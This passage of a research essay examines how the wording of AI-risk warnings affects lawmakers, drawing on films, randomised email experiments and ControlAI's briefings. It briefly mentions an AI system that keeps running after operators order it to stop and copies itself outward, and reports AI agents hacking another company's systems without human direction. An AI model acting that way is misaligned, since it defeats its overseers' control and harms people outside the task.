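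Information about the law strengthened people's belief that government responds to citizens by 0.07 standard deviations. The story added another 0.51. It also increased donations to climate lobbying groups by 19 percent and made people 54 percent more likely to click on a map of climate marches, a rise of about 4 percentage points from a low base. It had no detectable effect on whether they took steps to email Congress. Page and colleagues ran a follow-up survey one to four days later, disguised as a separate study. The story's effect on similar beliefs was then 0.2 standard deviations.

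These numbers are striking for a cartoon that cost $11,000, but its subject was political action, not a technological threat. Most participants were already worried about the climate, so the story did not have to persuade them that the danger was real, whereas a film about runaway AI would have to convince a doubtful official. In Witte's model of fear, people also need to see something they can do before they will act on a threat. Annie's march shows viewers such an action, but a film in which a secret agent defeats the machine does not show a committee what it could do.

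### Presidents and films

Journalists like to report that a film changed a president's mind. The evidence is good in one famous case and poor in another.

In *WarGames*, a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a world war. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) uses interviews and Reagan Library documents to reconstruct what followed. At a meeting about arms talks the next Wednesday, Reagan described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. Some lawmakers suppressed smiles or raised their eyebrows, but a week later Vessey told Reagan that the problem was much worse than he thought.

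The film made a danger vivid to the one person in the room who could order a study of it, but it also made him look faintly ridiculous to several of the others. His question led to memos and studies and, fifteen months later, to NSDD-145, a classified directive on computer security. The directive is written in thoroughly administrative language. In the Reagan Library text, a steering group evaluates the security of systems that handle sensitive information and gives guidance to a committee below it.

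The film raised a question that specialists could already answer. The engineer Willis Ware had written about the vulnerability of networked computers in 1967, and a small group inside the government had worried about it for more than a decade. The screenwriters had consulted Ware, who told them that their plot was plausible. Kaplan's account is good evidence that the film brought a known problem to the president's attention, but it can't show that the government would otherwise have ignored the problem. Congress later passed a law to override the directive because it gave the National Security Agency authority over private as well as government computers.

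*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, reached about 100 million Americans on 20 November 1983. Lowry, in *How 'The Day After' brought Americans together*, says that it "almost surely contributed to hastening the end of the Cold War". Reagan's diary supports a weaker claim. He watched an advance tape on 10 October and wrote in that day's diary entry (1983) that the film "left me greatly depressed". But he concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent a nuclear war, which was hardly a change of policy.

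Two days before the broadcast, Reagan called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to say that it showed "why we must keep on doing what we're doing". In his diary that day, he also described a "most sobering" briefing on the plan for responding to a nuclear attack. Anyone who credits the film for his later arms-control policy has to explain why the briefing mattered less. The diary is evidence that the film affected him emotionally, but its effect on policy is conjecture.

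The public didn't respond as either side had expected. *Before and after the day after* describes nationwide telephone surveys conducted on the evening of the broadcast, both before and after it. The film did not transform views of nuclear war or armaments, and the one surprising change was a rally in Reagan's favour. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, agrees that the film had little effect on opinion about a freeze on nuclear weapons, but credits it with drawing many people into the debate. Some 1982 polls found that eight in ten Americans already supported a freeze, so there may have been few people left to persuade.

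The most recent case is the weakest, and the only one about AI. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, reported that Joe Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, a White House aide who watched it with him, said that if Biden had not been concerned already, he "saw plenty more to worry about". The remark is close to a joke, and it allows that Biden may already have been concerned. He had by then spent months in meetings about AI, seen fake images of himself and heard a demonstration of voice cloning. Boak and O'Brien connect the order's rules on labelling AI content to those fakes. Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the film "helped inspire" the order, which Reed had not said.

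Cases of a film influencing a president become famous because policy changed afterwards. Presidents also watch many films that have no effect on policy, and people rarely write about those.

### How good is the dismissal?

*Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios* (Omaar, 2023), a statement to a Senate forum, provides material for a serious version of the objection. Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, was criticising religious language rather than films, specifically the phrase "God-like AI", which the investor Ian Hogarth had popularised. Omaar argued that such metaphors convey a narrative more than facts, and that their use is deliberately polarising.

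Omaar's main example was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva nicknamed the "God machine". Newspapers spread the fear that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, and some physicists wrote papers that encouraged them, but the collider ran without causing such a disaster. Omaar added that even specialists had not settled which AI disaster scenarios were most plausible.

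One argument is that science fiction can discredit a warning because legislators usually can't assess the technical evidence and have to rely on cues. On this view, they have some reason to discount a warning that reminds them of *The Terminator*, because a writer with strong evidence has less need to borrow the emotional force of a story, and because people have used similar imagery before about dangers that never materialised.

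This is a reasonable suspicion about the messenger, but it says very little about the danger. Resemblance to a film is evidence only if it is more common among false warnings than among true ones. In odds form:

odds after noticing the resemblance = odds before × (share of true warnings that resemble a film / share of false warnings that do)

If nine in ten true warnings about new technology resemble some film, and nine in ten false ones do too, the resemblance doesn't change the odds that a warning is true. Writers have imagined so many futures that the two rates are probably close. With *WarGames*, the resemblance existed partly because the screenwriters had asked an expert.

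Each plot detail added to a forecast makes the story more gripping but also makes the forecast less likely to come true in full. A legislator should therefore be more sceptical of a warning that a machine will come to hate its makers and attack on a particular date than of a warning that people may be unable to switch a machine off.

The collider comparison also has a weakness. Physicists could point out that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. There is no equally simple reassurance about AI systems more capable than any that exist, and Omaar did not claim there was. Omaar said policymakers will have to contend with the risk because experts disagree and policymakers can't tell who is right. Omaar proposed an institute to devise tests for artificial general intelligence and prepare a response plan. Although Omaar had criticized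 grandiose imagery, the proposal's benchmarks and notification procedures were modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

The scripted reply in the *Meeting Cheat Sheet* is less convincing. It cites the Nobel laureates and company heads who have issued warnings, which helps counter the suspicion that the idea came from a film. It adds that nuclear fission went from the laboratory to Hiroshima in under seven years. The fission example shows that a technology can arrive quickly, but it doesn't show that this one will.

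### Dropping the film without changing the vocabulary

A campaigner can remove *The Terminator* from a letter without adopting administrative language. The 2023 extinction statement, for example, mentions neither films nor audits. If officials take a letter more seriously without the film reference, a blunt extinction warning can benefit from the same omission. An experiment that compared a memo about killer robots with a memo about incident reports might therefore attribute an improvement to the administrative vocabulary when it came entirely from removing the science fiction.

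Language can also be everyday, neither fictional nor administrative. Overpeck recalls Thomas K. Jones, a defence official under Reagan, who said that everyone would survive a nuclear war "if there are enough shovels to go around". This did not sound like science fiction, but it was far more misleading than the film *The Day After*.

Leaving films out of a warning about AI probably helps, but only a little. The "killer robots" label barely affected the public, and some lawmakers have backed warnings that openly mention extinction. Campaigners do report hearing the objection that their warnings are science fiction, though, and they lose little by not mentioning a film, since readers can think of their own, as some focus-group members did after hearing about a real incident. Comparing the danger to a film may still be worthwhile if the listener already likes the film and someone with Vessey's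 standing can confirm that the danger is real.

Administrative language could have a separate effect, because some of a warning's resemblance to science fiction comes from the events it describes. "The system copied itself to outside computers and kept running after its operators ordered it to stop" sounds like a film even when told plainly. "Control failure during testing" avoids the resemblance, but an official who reads only that phrase won't know what the system did.

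## What do experiments on policymakers show about wording?

Researchers have run randomised experiments on state legislators, climate negotiators and military officers. One experiment was about AI, but none described an AI catastrophe. In several, researchers rewrote a message and recorded what officials did with it, so these experiments are more relevant to this question than any findings from online panels.

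### Six emails about AI

In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI governance lab at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislators. The emails invited them to a webinar on AI that December. Each legislator received one of six versions, chosen at random.

Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet. The control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each of these came in two versions, one framed around economic and technological competition and the other around AI's social and ethical effects. An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked a link, registered for the webinar or attended it.

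The published article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), reports that the stories raised engagement by 34 percent over the control emails and the expert information raised it by 28 percent. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories were at least as persuasive as expertise, which surprised them because people so often call for more technical expertise in AI policy. The ethical frame did as well as the economic one in both parties.

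These are relative increases. If 12 percent of control offices had engaged, a 34 percent rise would bring the figure to about 16 percent, and most offices would still have ignored the email.

We also learn little about wording from the comparison with the control, because the control emails offered so little to read. An office that opens a fact sheet on AI but not a think tank's website is probably responding to the content rather than the wording. The comparison between stories and expert information is more useful, and it showed a negligible difference. An administrative warning would resemble the expert emails more than the stories. If the result carried over to catastrophic risk, writing drily would make little difference to how policymakers respond.

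The result may not carry over to catastrophic AI risk. The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT's release, and none of the emails described a catastrophe. Unlike a future catastrophe, a wrongful arrest has a named victim, and legislators already know how to regulate the police. Clicks are also weak evidence of how legislators would vote. A click may come from an aide with a spare minute, and it doesn't show whether the reader was worried, sceptical or looking for something to oppose. The study therefore measured an early stage of uptake but not perceived urgency.

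Legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI were more likely to engage, whichever approach the email took. Few states would fall into that group now. The finding fits the pattern at Nate Soares's Harvard talk, where newcomers changed their views more than experts did. Legislators also engaged much more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, so the offices with the least access to information were often the least likely to engage.

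### What gets an email opened

Cost estimates are among the most administrative forms of persuasion. To test them, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues emailed 6,509 state legislators about child maltreatment in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (2022). One group received national figures on how common maltreatment is, and another received figures for their own state. A third received the state figures plus an estimate of what maltreatment cost the state's child welfare, special education and criminal justice systems. The researchers also changed the subject line to match each version.

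In the first mailing, 22.8 percent of offices opened the email that mentioned economic impact, compared with 18.5 percent for the email with national figures and 14.9 percent for the one with state figures alone. The economic version's lead over the national one came from Democrats, 28.4 percent of whom opened the economic version and 19.3 percent the national one. Republicans opened the two at almost the same rate.

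Asking legislators what they like may be a poor way to choose a vocabulary. In an earlier survey, legislators rated economic evidence and local data as extremely important, and Republicans were especially keen. But in the email experiment, Republicans did not respond to the economic evidence, and local data alone did not help with either party. A senator who tells a campaigner to "send me something with numbers and thresholds" may be describing how she would like to make decisions rather than what she would respond to.

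The differences were also no longer statistically significant once Purtle and colleagues accounted for similar behavior among legislators in the same state. They had assigned each state a single version so that legislators in the same chamber would not compare different emails. By a standard approximation, the similar behavior meant that the 6,509 legislators provided about as much information as a few hundred unrelated people.

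Only about 3 percent of offices clicked through to the policy brief, with no significant difference between versions, and 16 legislators in total asked for a consultation after the first mailing. Readers see the subject line first, so the economic wording can at most have led more offices to open the email. The same would apply to a message about AI. Using "extinction" or "incident reporting" in the subject line might produce very different opening rates, but the offices that opened the message might then treat it the same way.

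Earlier experiments give a rough idea of how much the wording of an email's subject line affects whether policymakers open it. Purtle and colleagues cite a series from 2020 in which some subject lines emphasised disparities between groups and others did not. The rates at which state legislators opened the emails differed by at most 21 percent in relative terms.

*Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes five randomised trials in which a Penn State team tested emails about substance use. The recipients were federal and state policymakers whom the team had identified as champions of the issue. More of them clicked on the attached fact sheet when senders wrote about their own experience of substance use, or their own reasons for studying it, than when the email contained no story. When senders told someone else's story, engagement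 did not improve and sometimes fell.

In both the Penn State experiment and the AI experiment, a story about a third party did no better than plain information. The think tank's stories about other people raised engagement in the AI experiment, but the control there described an organisation. The Penn State control email already contained facts about the issue, so the two results do not conflict.

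Nobody can give a legislator a first-hand account of human extinction, but an engineer who watched an AI system keep running after an order to stop could give a first-hand account of that. An official incident report would probably leave the engineer out, because such reports tend to describe what the system did and omit who saw it and what they thought. If the Penn State result holds for AI, administrative language may get less attention because of this omission, for reasons unrelated to how frightening the message is. A campaigner could avoid this by putting the engineer's name and account in the covering letter.

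### From a click to a position

A few experiments have measured actions closer to a vote. The political scientist Adam Zelizer described one in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. Zelizer worked for a caucus (a group of legislators with a shared interest) in a southern state legislature, prepared briefings on 16 real bills, and gave each of about 75 legislators briefings on four of them, chosen at random. Legislators became more likely to cosponsor the bills they had been briefed on. Information can therefore change what legislators do in public, at least on ordinary bills and when it comes from someone who works for their caucus.

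The source of information seems to matter a great deal. In *Limits of Lobbying*, Zelizer reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and finds no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' public positions. The same expertise did change those positions when a legislative staffer provided it. This comparison, which changes the messenger but keeps the content fixed, is cleaner than most of the available comparisons of wording.

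Legislators discounted lobbyists' expertise even though lobbyists know how to write about compliance and thresholds, so administrative language alone may not make an advocacy group more credible. A note that reads like the work of the legislature's own research office could gain some of that office's credibility, but a legislator who sees an advocacy group's name at the top of the page is unlikely to mistake it for her own staff's work. It seems more promising for the group to persuade the staffer, who will then describe the risk in the office's usual language.

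Staff summaries complicate any test of wording. If a staffer summarises a letter before the legislator sees it, "could kill every person on Earth" may become "safety concerns", and the legislator will never read the wording that the experimenter randomised.

### Probabilities in words and in numbers

Evidence suggests that wording influences even experienced politicians. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and found them at least as prone to common choice anomalies as people outside politics. The framing of a risky choice strongly affected the politicians' decisions. They were also more inclined than other people to stick with a policy when the researchers presented it as the status quo.

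The second finding may be more useful for AI. Administrative language often presents oversight as an extension of what governments already do for aircraft or medicines, which could make a new law feel like a continuation of existing policy. An opponent can use the same tendency to favor existing policy by pointing out that the current policy on AI is to have no such law. Neither side would need to mention catastrophe. However, the experiments used artificial tasks, and a politician who is swayed by framing in a questionnaire may get better advice before a real vote.

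Administrative warnings often contain probabilities, and officials have long disagreed about whether to express them in words or numbers. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested the difference on 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers around the rank of colonel. The officials read fictional proposals, such as a mission to rescue hostages. In one version, intelligence analysts thought it "likely" that the hostages were at the suspected location, and in another they put the chance at 65 percent. The officials then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for the mission and for waiting for more information.

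Numerical estimates made officials less willing to act in a group of 199 who read only the hostage proposal, although critics had feared that figures would create an illusion of rigour and make officials readier to act. Average support for the mission was 5.33 when the estimates were in words and 4.52 when they were in numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Both differences are close to half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect.

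The other group, of 208 officials, read three proposals with varying odds. Numbers had an overall effect on support close to zero, but they lowered support for the same version of the hostage proposal by 0.92 points. The finding therefore replicated for the hostage scenario but did not clearly extend to the other two, a drone strike and aid to foreign security forces. In a much larger sample of the public, numbers reduced support overall.

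Numerical warnings made officials more hesitant about a proposed action, which does not necessarily mean more cautious about AI. Hesitation favours safety when the proposal is to let a company release a powerful model. But if the proposal is a licensing law, officials who want more information before acting will delay it, and a campaigner who adds a carefully estimated probability to a letter might prompt a request for further study.

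In most of the material that Friedman and colleagues describe, the officials were also judging probabilities of 50 percent or more, and the figures in AI warnings are often much lower. The choice between words and numbers could matter more for low probabilities. American intelligence standards use "remote" or "almost no chance" for a 1 percent chance. The invented warning in the first section gives a 1 percent chance that everyone dies, and an official who follows these standards could report that as a remote possibility.

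Administrative language can be imprecise. In a 2015 memorandum, the US Defense Intelligence Agency stated that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages" to portray likelihood. At the time, the Department of Homeland Security sorted terrorist threats into tiers such as "elevated" and "imminent", which had no clear numerical meaning. Adopting official vocabulary to make AI risk sound more rigorous may therefore convey less information.

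When Friedman and colleagues asked officials to supply the estimates, those who answered in percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from a list of phrases, particularly if they were already poor at the task. Training may help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

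The clearest test of how policymakers respond to a forecast took place at COP21, the 2015 climate summit in Paris. In *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017) recruited 217 policymakers, including eight heads of delegations. More than half of the participants were active negotiators. Participants first estimated how likely various amounts of warming were by 2100. They then saw climate model forecasts for a specific emissions path and estimated the probabilities again for that path.

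All participants saw a box showing the average forecast and the range covering 90 percent of the models. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw dots for the models outside that range, and a third saw a dot for every model.

Most people moved their estimates towards the models' forecasts, but not far. About 19 percent adopted the forecasts almost exactly, 61 percent moved towards them, and 18 percent did not change any of their estimates. On average, policymakers gave more weight to their earlier beliefs than to the forecasts. People who saw every model's forecast ended up closer to the forecasts than those who saw the simple range, although they rated the formats as equally credible.

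It helped for every outcome except warming above 4°C, the most extreme one offered. This single result may be due to chance, but it is discouraging for anyone communicating catastrophic AI risk, because campaigners who improve the presentation of a forecast mainly want to change what officials believe about the worst case.

Only 18 percent of participants initially gave probabilities that added up to 100 percent, so an official who reads "1 percent" may not treat it as a probability. Negotiators' estimates also stayed further from the forecasts than those of other policymakers. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that the negotiators may have been reluctant to depart from their country's position. If so, better wording may do little to sway a legislator whose party has already taken a side on AI.

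These studies disagree about how far results from the public apply to officials. Friedman and colleagues found that the two groups generally responded similarly. Bosetti and colleagues repeated their experiment with 140 business students. The students started from similar beliefs but moved closer to the forecasts, and the format did not affect them. Testing only students would therefore have missed the format's effect on officials. Experiments on online panels can suggest what to test on officials, but a null result among the public is a poor reason not to test it.

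### What officials already believed about AI

A message can do little to raise support among officials who already agree with it. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) surveyed 129 state legislators between late 2021 and early 2022. Of these, 96 percent supported careful management of AI, and 65 percent thought it better to start regulating now than to wait. But only 45 percent would support a law requiring companies to do risk assessments for certain AI products, though this was the second most popular type of legislation in the survey.

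Support fell as the request became more specific and more administrative. This is some evidence against the hope that legislators who resist dramatic warnings will readily agree to an audit, since many accepted the general case for action but did not endorse the specific administrative request. The exact figures deserve little weight because the questions differed in more than wording and only about 2 percent of the legislators the researchers approached took part.

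Responses to administrative vocabulary also differ by party. Two-thirds of the Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of the Republicans, most of whom favoured less formal oversight. Republicans were about 31 percentage points less supportive of increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI. Support for required risk assessments did not differ significantly between the parties. A Republican might therefore accept the assessment but object to the agency that would read it, much as the conservative focus groups of 2026 objected to bureaucracy.

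*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and a similar number in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. The share who expected AI's overall impact by 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent.

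No wording experiment on officials has produced a shift of that size. The surveys cannot prove that ChatGPT caused the shift, because much else happened that year, including a good deal of public alarm about AI. But they suggest that officials' opinions do not depend mainly on how campaigners write, since many officials changed their minds while the technology was changing.

Many officials were also concerned about AI without being ready to act on it. Large majorities expected AI to increase surveillance and misinformation, yet 57 percent thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years. About half felt they knew too little to make such decisions. If Witte's model of fear is right, these officials need a clear description of the available safeguards more than a blunter warning.

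### When the words and the bill change together

Outside experiments, legislators often change their language and their demands at the same time. Jacobson and colleagues describe a 2019 Idaho bill on pretrial risk assessment, the use of algorithms to help judges decide whom to release before trial. Its supporters first argued that the algorithms could introduce racial bias. Opponents replied that this bias was speculative, while the existing bail system was already visibly unfair. The sponsor then shifted the argument to transparency and the need to "see inside the black box", and the legislature passed the bill unanimously.

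The new support may not have come from the neutral, technical language alone, because legislators also removed the requirement that the tools be shown to be free from bias. The final law only gave the public access to the information behind them. Nobody can tell how much of the support came from the new argument and how much from the lighter requirements. Both probably contributed, since an argument about transparency leads naturally to a bill that requires only transparency.

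Administrative tools did not always avoid conflict either. In 2019 Illinois passed a law with bipartisan support that required employers to tell job applicants if AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires to the state. The amendment involved no fee, certification or enforcement, and a Republican supporter described it as "dipping our toe in the water", but a small bloc of Republicans still voted against it. A reporting rule that sounds routine can become contentious when people disagree about what the reports might reveal, and AI companies could disagree sharply about what counts as a loss of control.

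### How large the missing experiment would have to be

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested different wordings of AI risk on legislators, their staff or civil servants, although one may be under way. A simple experiment would send every office a warning with the same sender, facts and request, vary only the vocabulary, and compare how many offices accept a briefing.

It would need many offices. Suppose that 12 percent respond to one version and 15 percent to the other. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80 percent power, and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when no difference exists. With those standards, the approximate number of offices for each version is:

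n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two response rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen standards. The sum is 7.85 × (0.1056 + 0.1275) / 0.0009, or about 2,030 offices per version. The same standards give these figures for other outcomes:

| Difference to detect | Officials per version |
|---|---|
| Clicks rise from 3 to 4 percent | 5,300 |
| Accepted briefings rise from 4 to 6 percent | 1,900 |
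| Engagement rises from 12 to 15 percent | 2,000 |
| Engagement rises from 12 to 20 percent | 330 |
| Urgency ratings differ by 0.2 standard deviations | 390 |

The United States has 7,383 state legislators, enough to test two versions of a message at 2,030 offices each. A single mailing could compare science fiction, existential and administrative wording only without a standard correction for the extra chances of a false positive across three comparisons. With the correction, each version would need about 2,700 offices, or about 8,100 in total. Two versions would be safer, and most campaigners would probably learn more from comparing existential with administrative language.

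Comparing two versions requires 4,060 participants, more than any national parliament has. Even China's National People's Congress has just under 3,000 members. If researchers divided the 650 members of Britain's House of Commons into two groups, they could reliably detect a rise from 12 to 20 percent but would usually miss a smaller one, so a null result would not show that wording is irrelevant.

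The table also helps interpret the existing null results. In the child maltreatment study, only about 3 percent of offices clicked on the policy brief. Detecting a rise to 4 percent would require 10,600 offices, even if every office responded independently. The economic evidence could therefore have increased clicks by a third without researchers being able to detect it.

Spillover between offices would be another difficulty. Legislators in the same chamber talk, and a senator who receives a letter about audits may learn that the same group sent her colleague one about extinction. Assigning whole states to one version would prevent this but reduce statistical precision, as it did for Purtle and colleagues. An experimenter could instead write to only one member of each committee, but the sample would then include far fewer offices.

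Perceived urgency is harder to measure than uptake because officials have to answer questions about it, although the table makes it look easier. With 129 respondents, as in the survey of state legislators, researchers comparing two wordings could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. With 504, the number of local officials who took part in 2023, they could detect differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation, and there are many more local officials to ask. But few local officials will ever vote on a law about catastrophic AI risk. Researchers could therefore learn which wording gets state legislators to accept a briefing and which wording worries local officials more, but not whether the legislators who accepted had become less worried.

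## How have lawmakers responded to blunt warnings of extinction?

Outside experiments, campaigners have warned hundreds of legislators about extinction in person. Most of the available accounts come from ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Its staff brief legislators, then ask them to sign a public statement containing the word "extinction". When the campaign began, people told the staff that lawmakers would never support such strong wording.

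### A blunt claim with a routine remedy

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI policy adviser García Martínez describes meeting more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Slightly more than a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Most had only used AI for simple tasks, such as help with a speech. One in three agreed to support ControlAI's campaign publicly, which meant acknowledging the concern that AI could cause human extinction and calling for regulation of the most advanced systems.

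The prediction that nobody would sign was wrong, but the pitch was less blunt than the statement's critics might have imagined. García Martínez advises campaigners to start with the 2023 extinction statement and hand over the list of people who signed it, rather than open with "AI poses an extinction risk". A listener who hears that claim will ask how, and a campaigner without a scientific reputation is badly placed to answer. Parliamentarians who are handed the list scan it and sometimes remark on a name ("Oh, there's even Bill Gates").

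The pitch also draws on the ordinary rules of other dangerous industries. Engineers must show that a bridge can bear several times its expected load, drug companies must complete trials, and regulators must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. García Martínez then asks why governments should treat AI differently. The parliamentarians heard a warning of extinction backed by famous scientists and then an administrative remedy, so it is impossible to tell which part persuaded them.

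ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which they signed, is also a mixture. Its first sentence attributes the concern about extinction to Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads, so strictly speaking signatories affirm only that these people expressed it. In the next lines, signatories praise specialised AI for boosting growth and public services, warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and ask Britain to keep its existing promise of binding regulation. The security warning is the boldest claim they make in their own voice, and a cautious MP could defend the whole statement in public.

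The campaign had grown to 125 parliamentary signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. About 48.5 percent of the politicians who were not supporters before a meeting went on to sign. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI in March, counted 279 lawmakers briefed across all the countries where the group works.

In the United States, ControlAI reports more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. Only 18 members had received one by the time lgonza wrote, so staff attended most of the briefings. The American totals count meetings rather than signatures, so they show how willing offices are to listen but not how many were persuaded.

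### What the signatures are worth

Nearly all these figures come from ControlAI. lgonza declares a conflict of interest as a member of Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. Still, the signatories' names are public, so a false count would be easy to expose. García Martínez also judges success by what parliamentarians do after a briefing and sensibly ignores their compliments, because they are too polite to call it a waste of time.

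Self-selection is a bigger problem. Parliamentarians who agree to a 45-minute briefing about AI risk are probably more open to its warning than those who ignore the invitation. Nearly half of those briefed signed, but the Westminster signatories are split almost equally between the two houses, so only about 7 percent of the 650 MPs had signed. If ControlAI could brief every MP, the share who signed would probably fall between those two figures.

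Signing also carries little political risk, especially for members of the House of Lords, who never face voters. Fewer parliamentarians have gone on to sponsor legislation. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill with 11 MPs as co-sponsors. He also introduced a ControlAI bill against superintelligence as a private member's bill. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

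The amendment is a good example of how blunt language becomes administrative when its supporters draft legislation. It would let a minister switch off AI systems, or the data centres that run them, during an "AI security or operational emergency". This means a situation that is reasonably likely to harm people severely and on a large scale, disrupt much of the country's critical infrastructure or seriously weaken national security. The minister would also have to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. Securitisation theory predicts this kind of emergency power.

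lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks its recruitment at or near the top for speed. This depends on whom one counts. Including peers and members of devolved legislatures, ControlAI gained about 94 signatories a year, roughly twice the rate of Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill. Counting MPs alone, both gained about 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months. ControlAI's record remains impressive for a team of about three people working on an unfamiliar issue, whereas the People's Pledge had well-connected leaders and a sympathetic press.

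Comparing these campaigns could not isolate the effect of the word "extinction", even if they were perfectly matched. The same advisers would have to offer half of the parliamentarians a statement about "severe risks" instead and compare the results. The existing record doesn't show whether 60 percent would sign the milder version, which would mean the word was reducing support for ControlAI, or 30 percent, which would mean it was increasing support.

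The rise from one in three to nearly one in two suggests that other factors matter. The campaign asked about extinction in both periods, so the word cannot explain the increase. By 2026, the advisers had more practice, new signatories could see a long list of colleagues who had signed, and AI had become more capable. The two percentages may also count slightly different groups.

### September 2026

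A much less controlled test took place in Washington. Few members of Congress had expressed strong views beforehand. *What Washington Says About AGI*, an analysis that used AI models to find and score every member's public statements, found about 20 who took artificial general intelligence seriously. Roughly a third of them were mainly worried about losing a race to China. The scores are noisy, and politicians don't always say what they believe.

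Some lawmakers were already worried in private or in small meetings. At a House subcommittee roundtable in April 2026, the Arizona Republican Eli Crane asked the experts whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction" (Office of Rep. Dave Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, doubted that Congress would act before "the house is on fire". In July, AI agents built by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems without human direction.

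Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic after four months when he wrote on X, on Tuesday 8 September, that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Coxon gave up equity in the company to leave, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

Anthropic staff then repeated the warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. He also agreed with Coxon that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Samuel Marks, another employee, wrote that extinction could come in the next few years.

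Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within three days. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described a wide range of proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu pushed a bipartisan bill that would require a human-operated "kill switch". Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress.

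One blunt warning therefore prompted calls for both emergency and routine measures. Lawmakers seem to have favored the measures that suited their existing views. Sanders was already a fierce critic of the industry, and Lieu had signed a statement on AI extinction risk years earlier. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had introduced the kill-switch bill with Lieu, responded to the panic by asking for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking".

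One Democrat, the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) on a House committee, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility. But the lawmaker still supported creating a select committee, because its members could learn about AI so that the ranking member's own staff would not have to. This is one anonymous remark, but it shows that a legislator can reject a prediction and still accept a modest institutional response.

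Congressional leaders did little. The House had four working days left before the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use them for a narrow bill on data centres. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Johnson spoke of a "partnership" with AI companies. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won control.

On 12 September the heads of several AI companies called for more oversight. President Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", according to the Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was more receptive. On the evening of the appeal, he spoke with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar about legislation they were working on, and he later said that Congress could put guardrails around "more consequential threats" without losing the AI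 race. So at least one Republican leader pursued the issue after the warnings, but he restated them in much milder terms.

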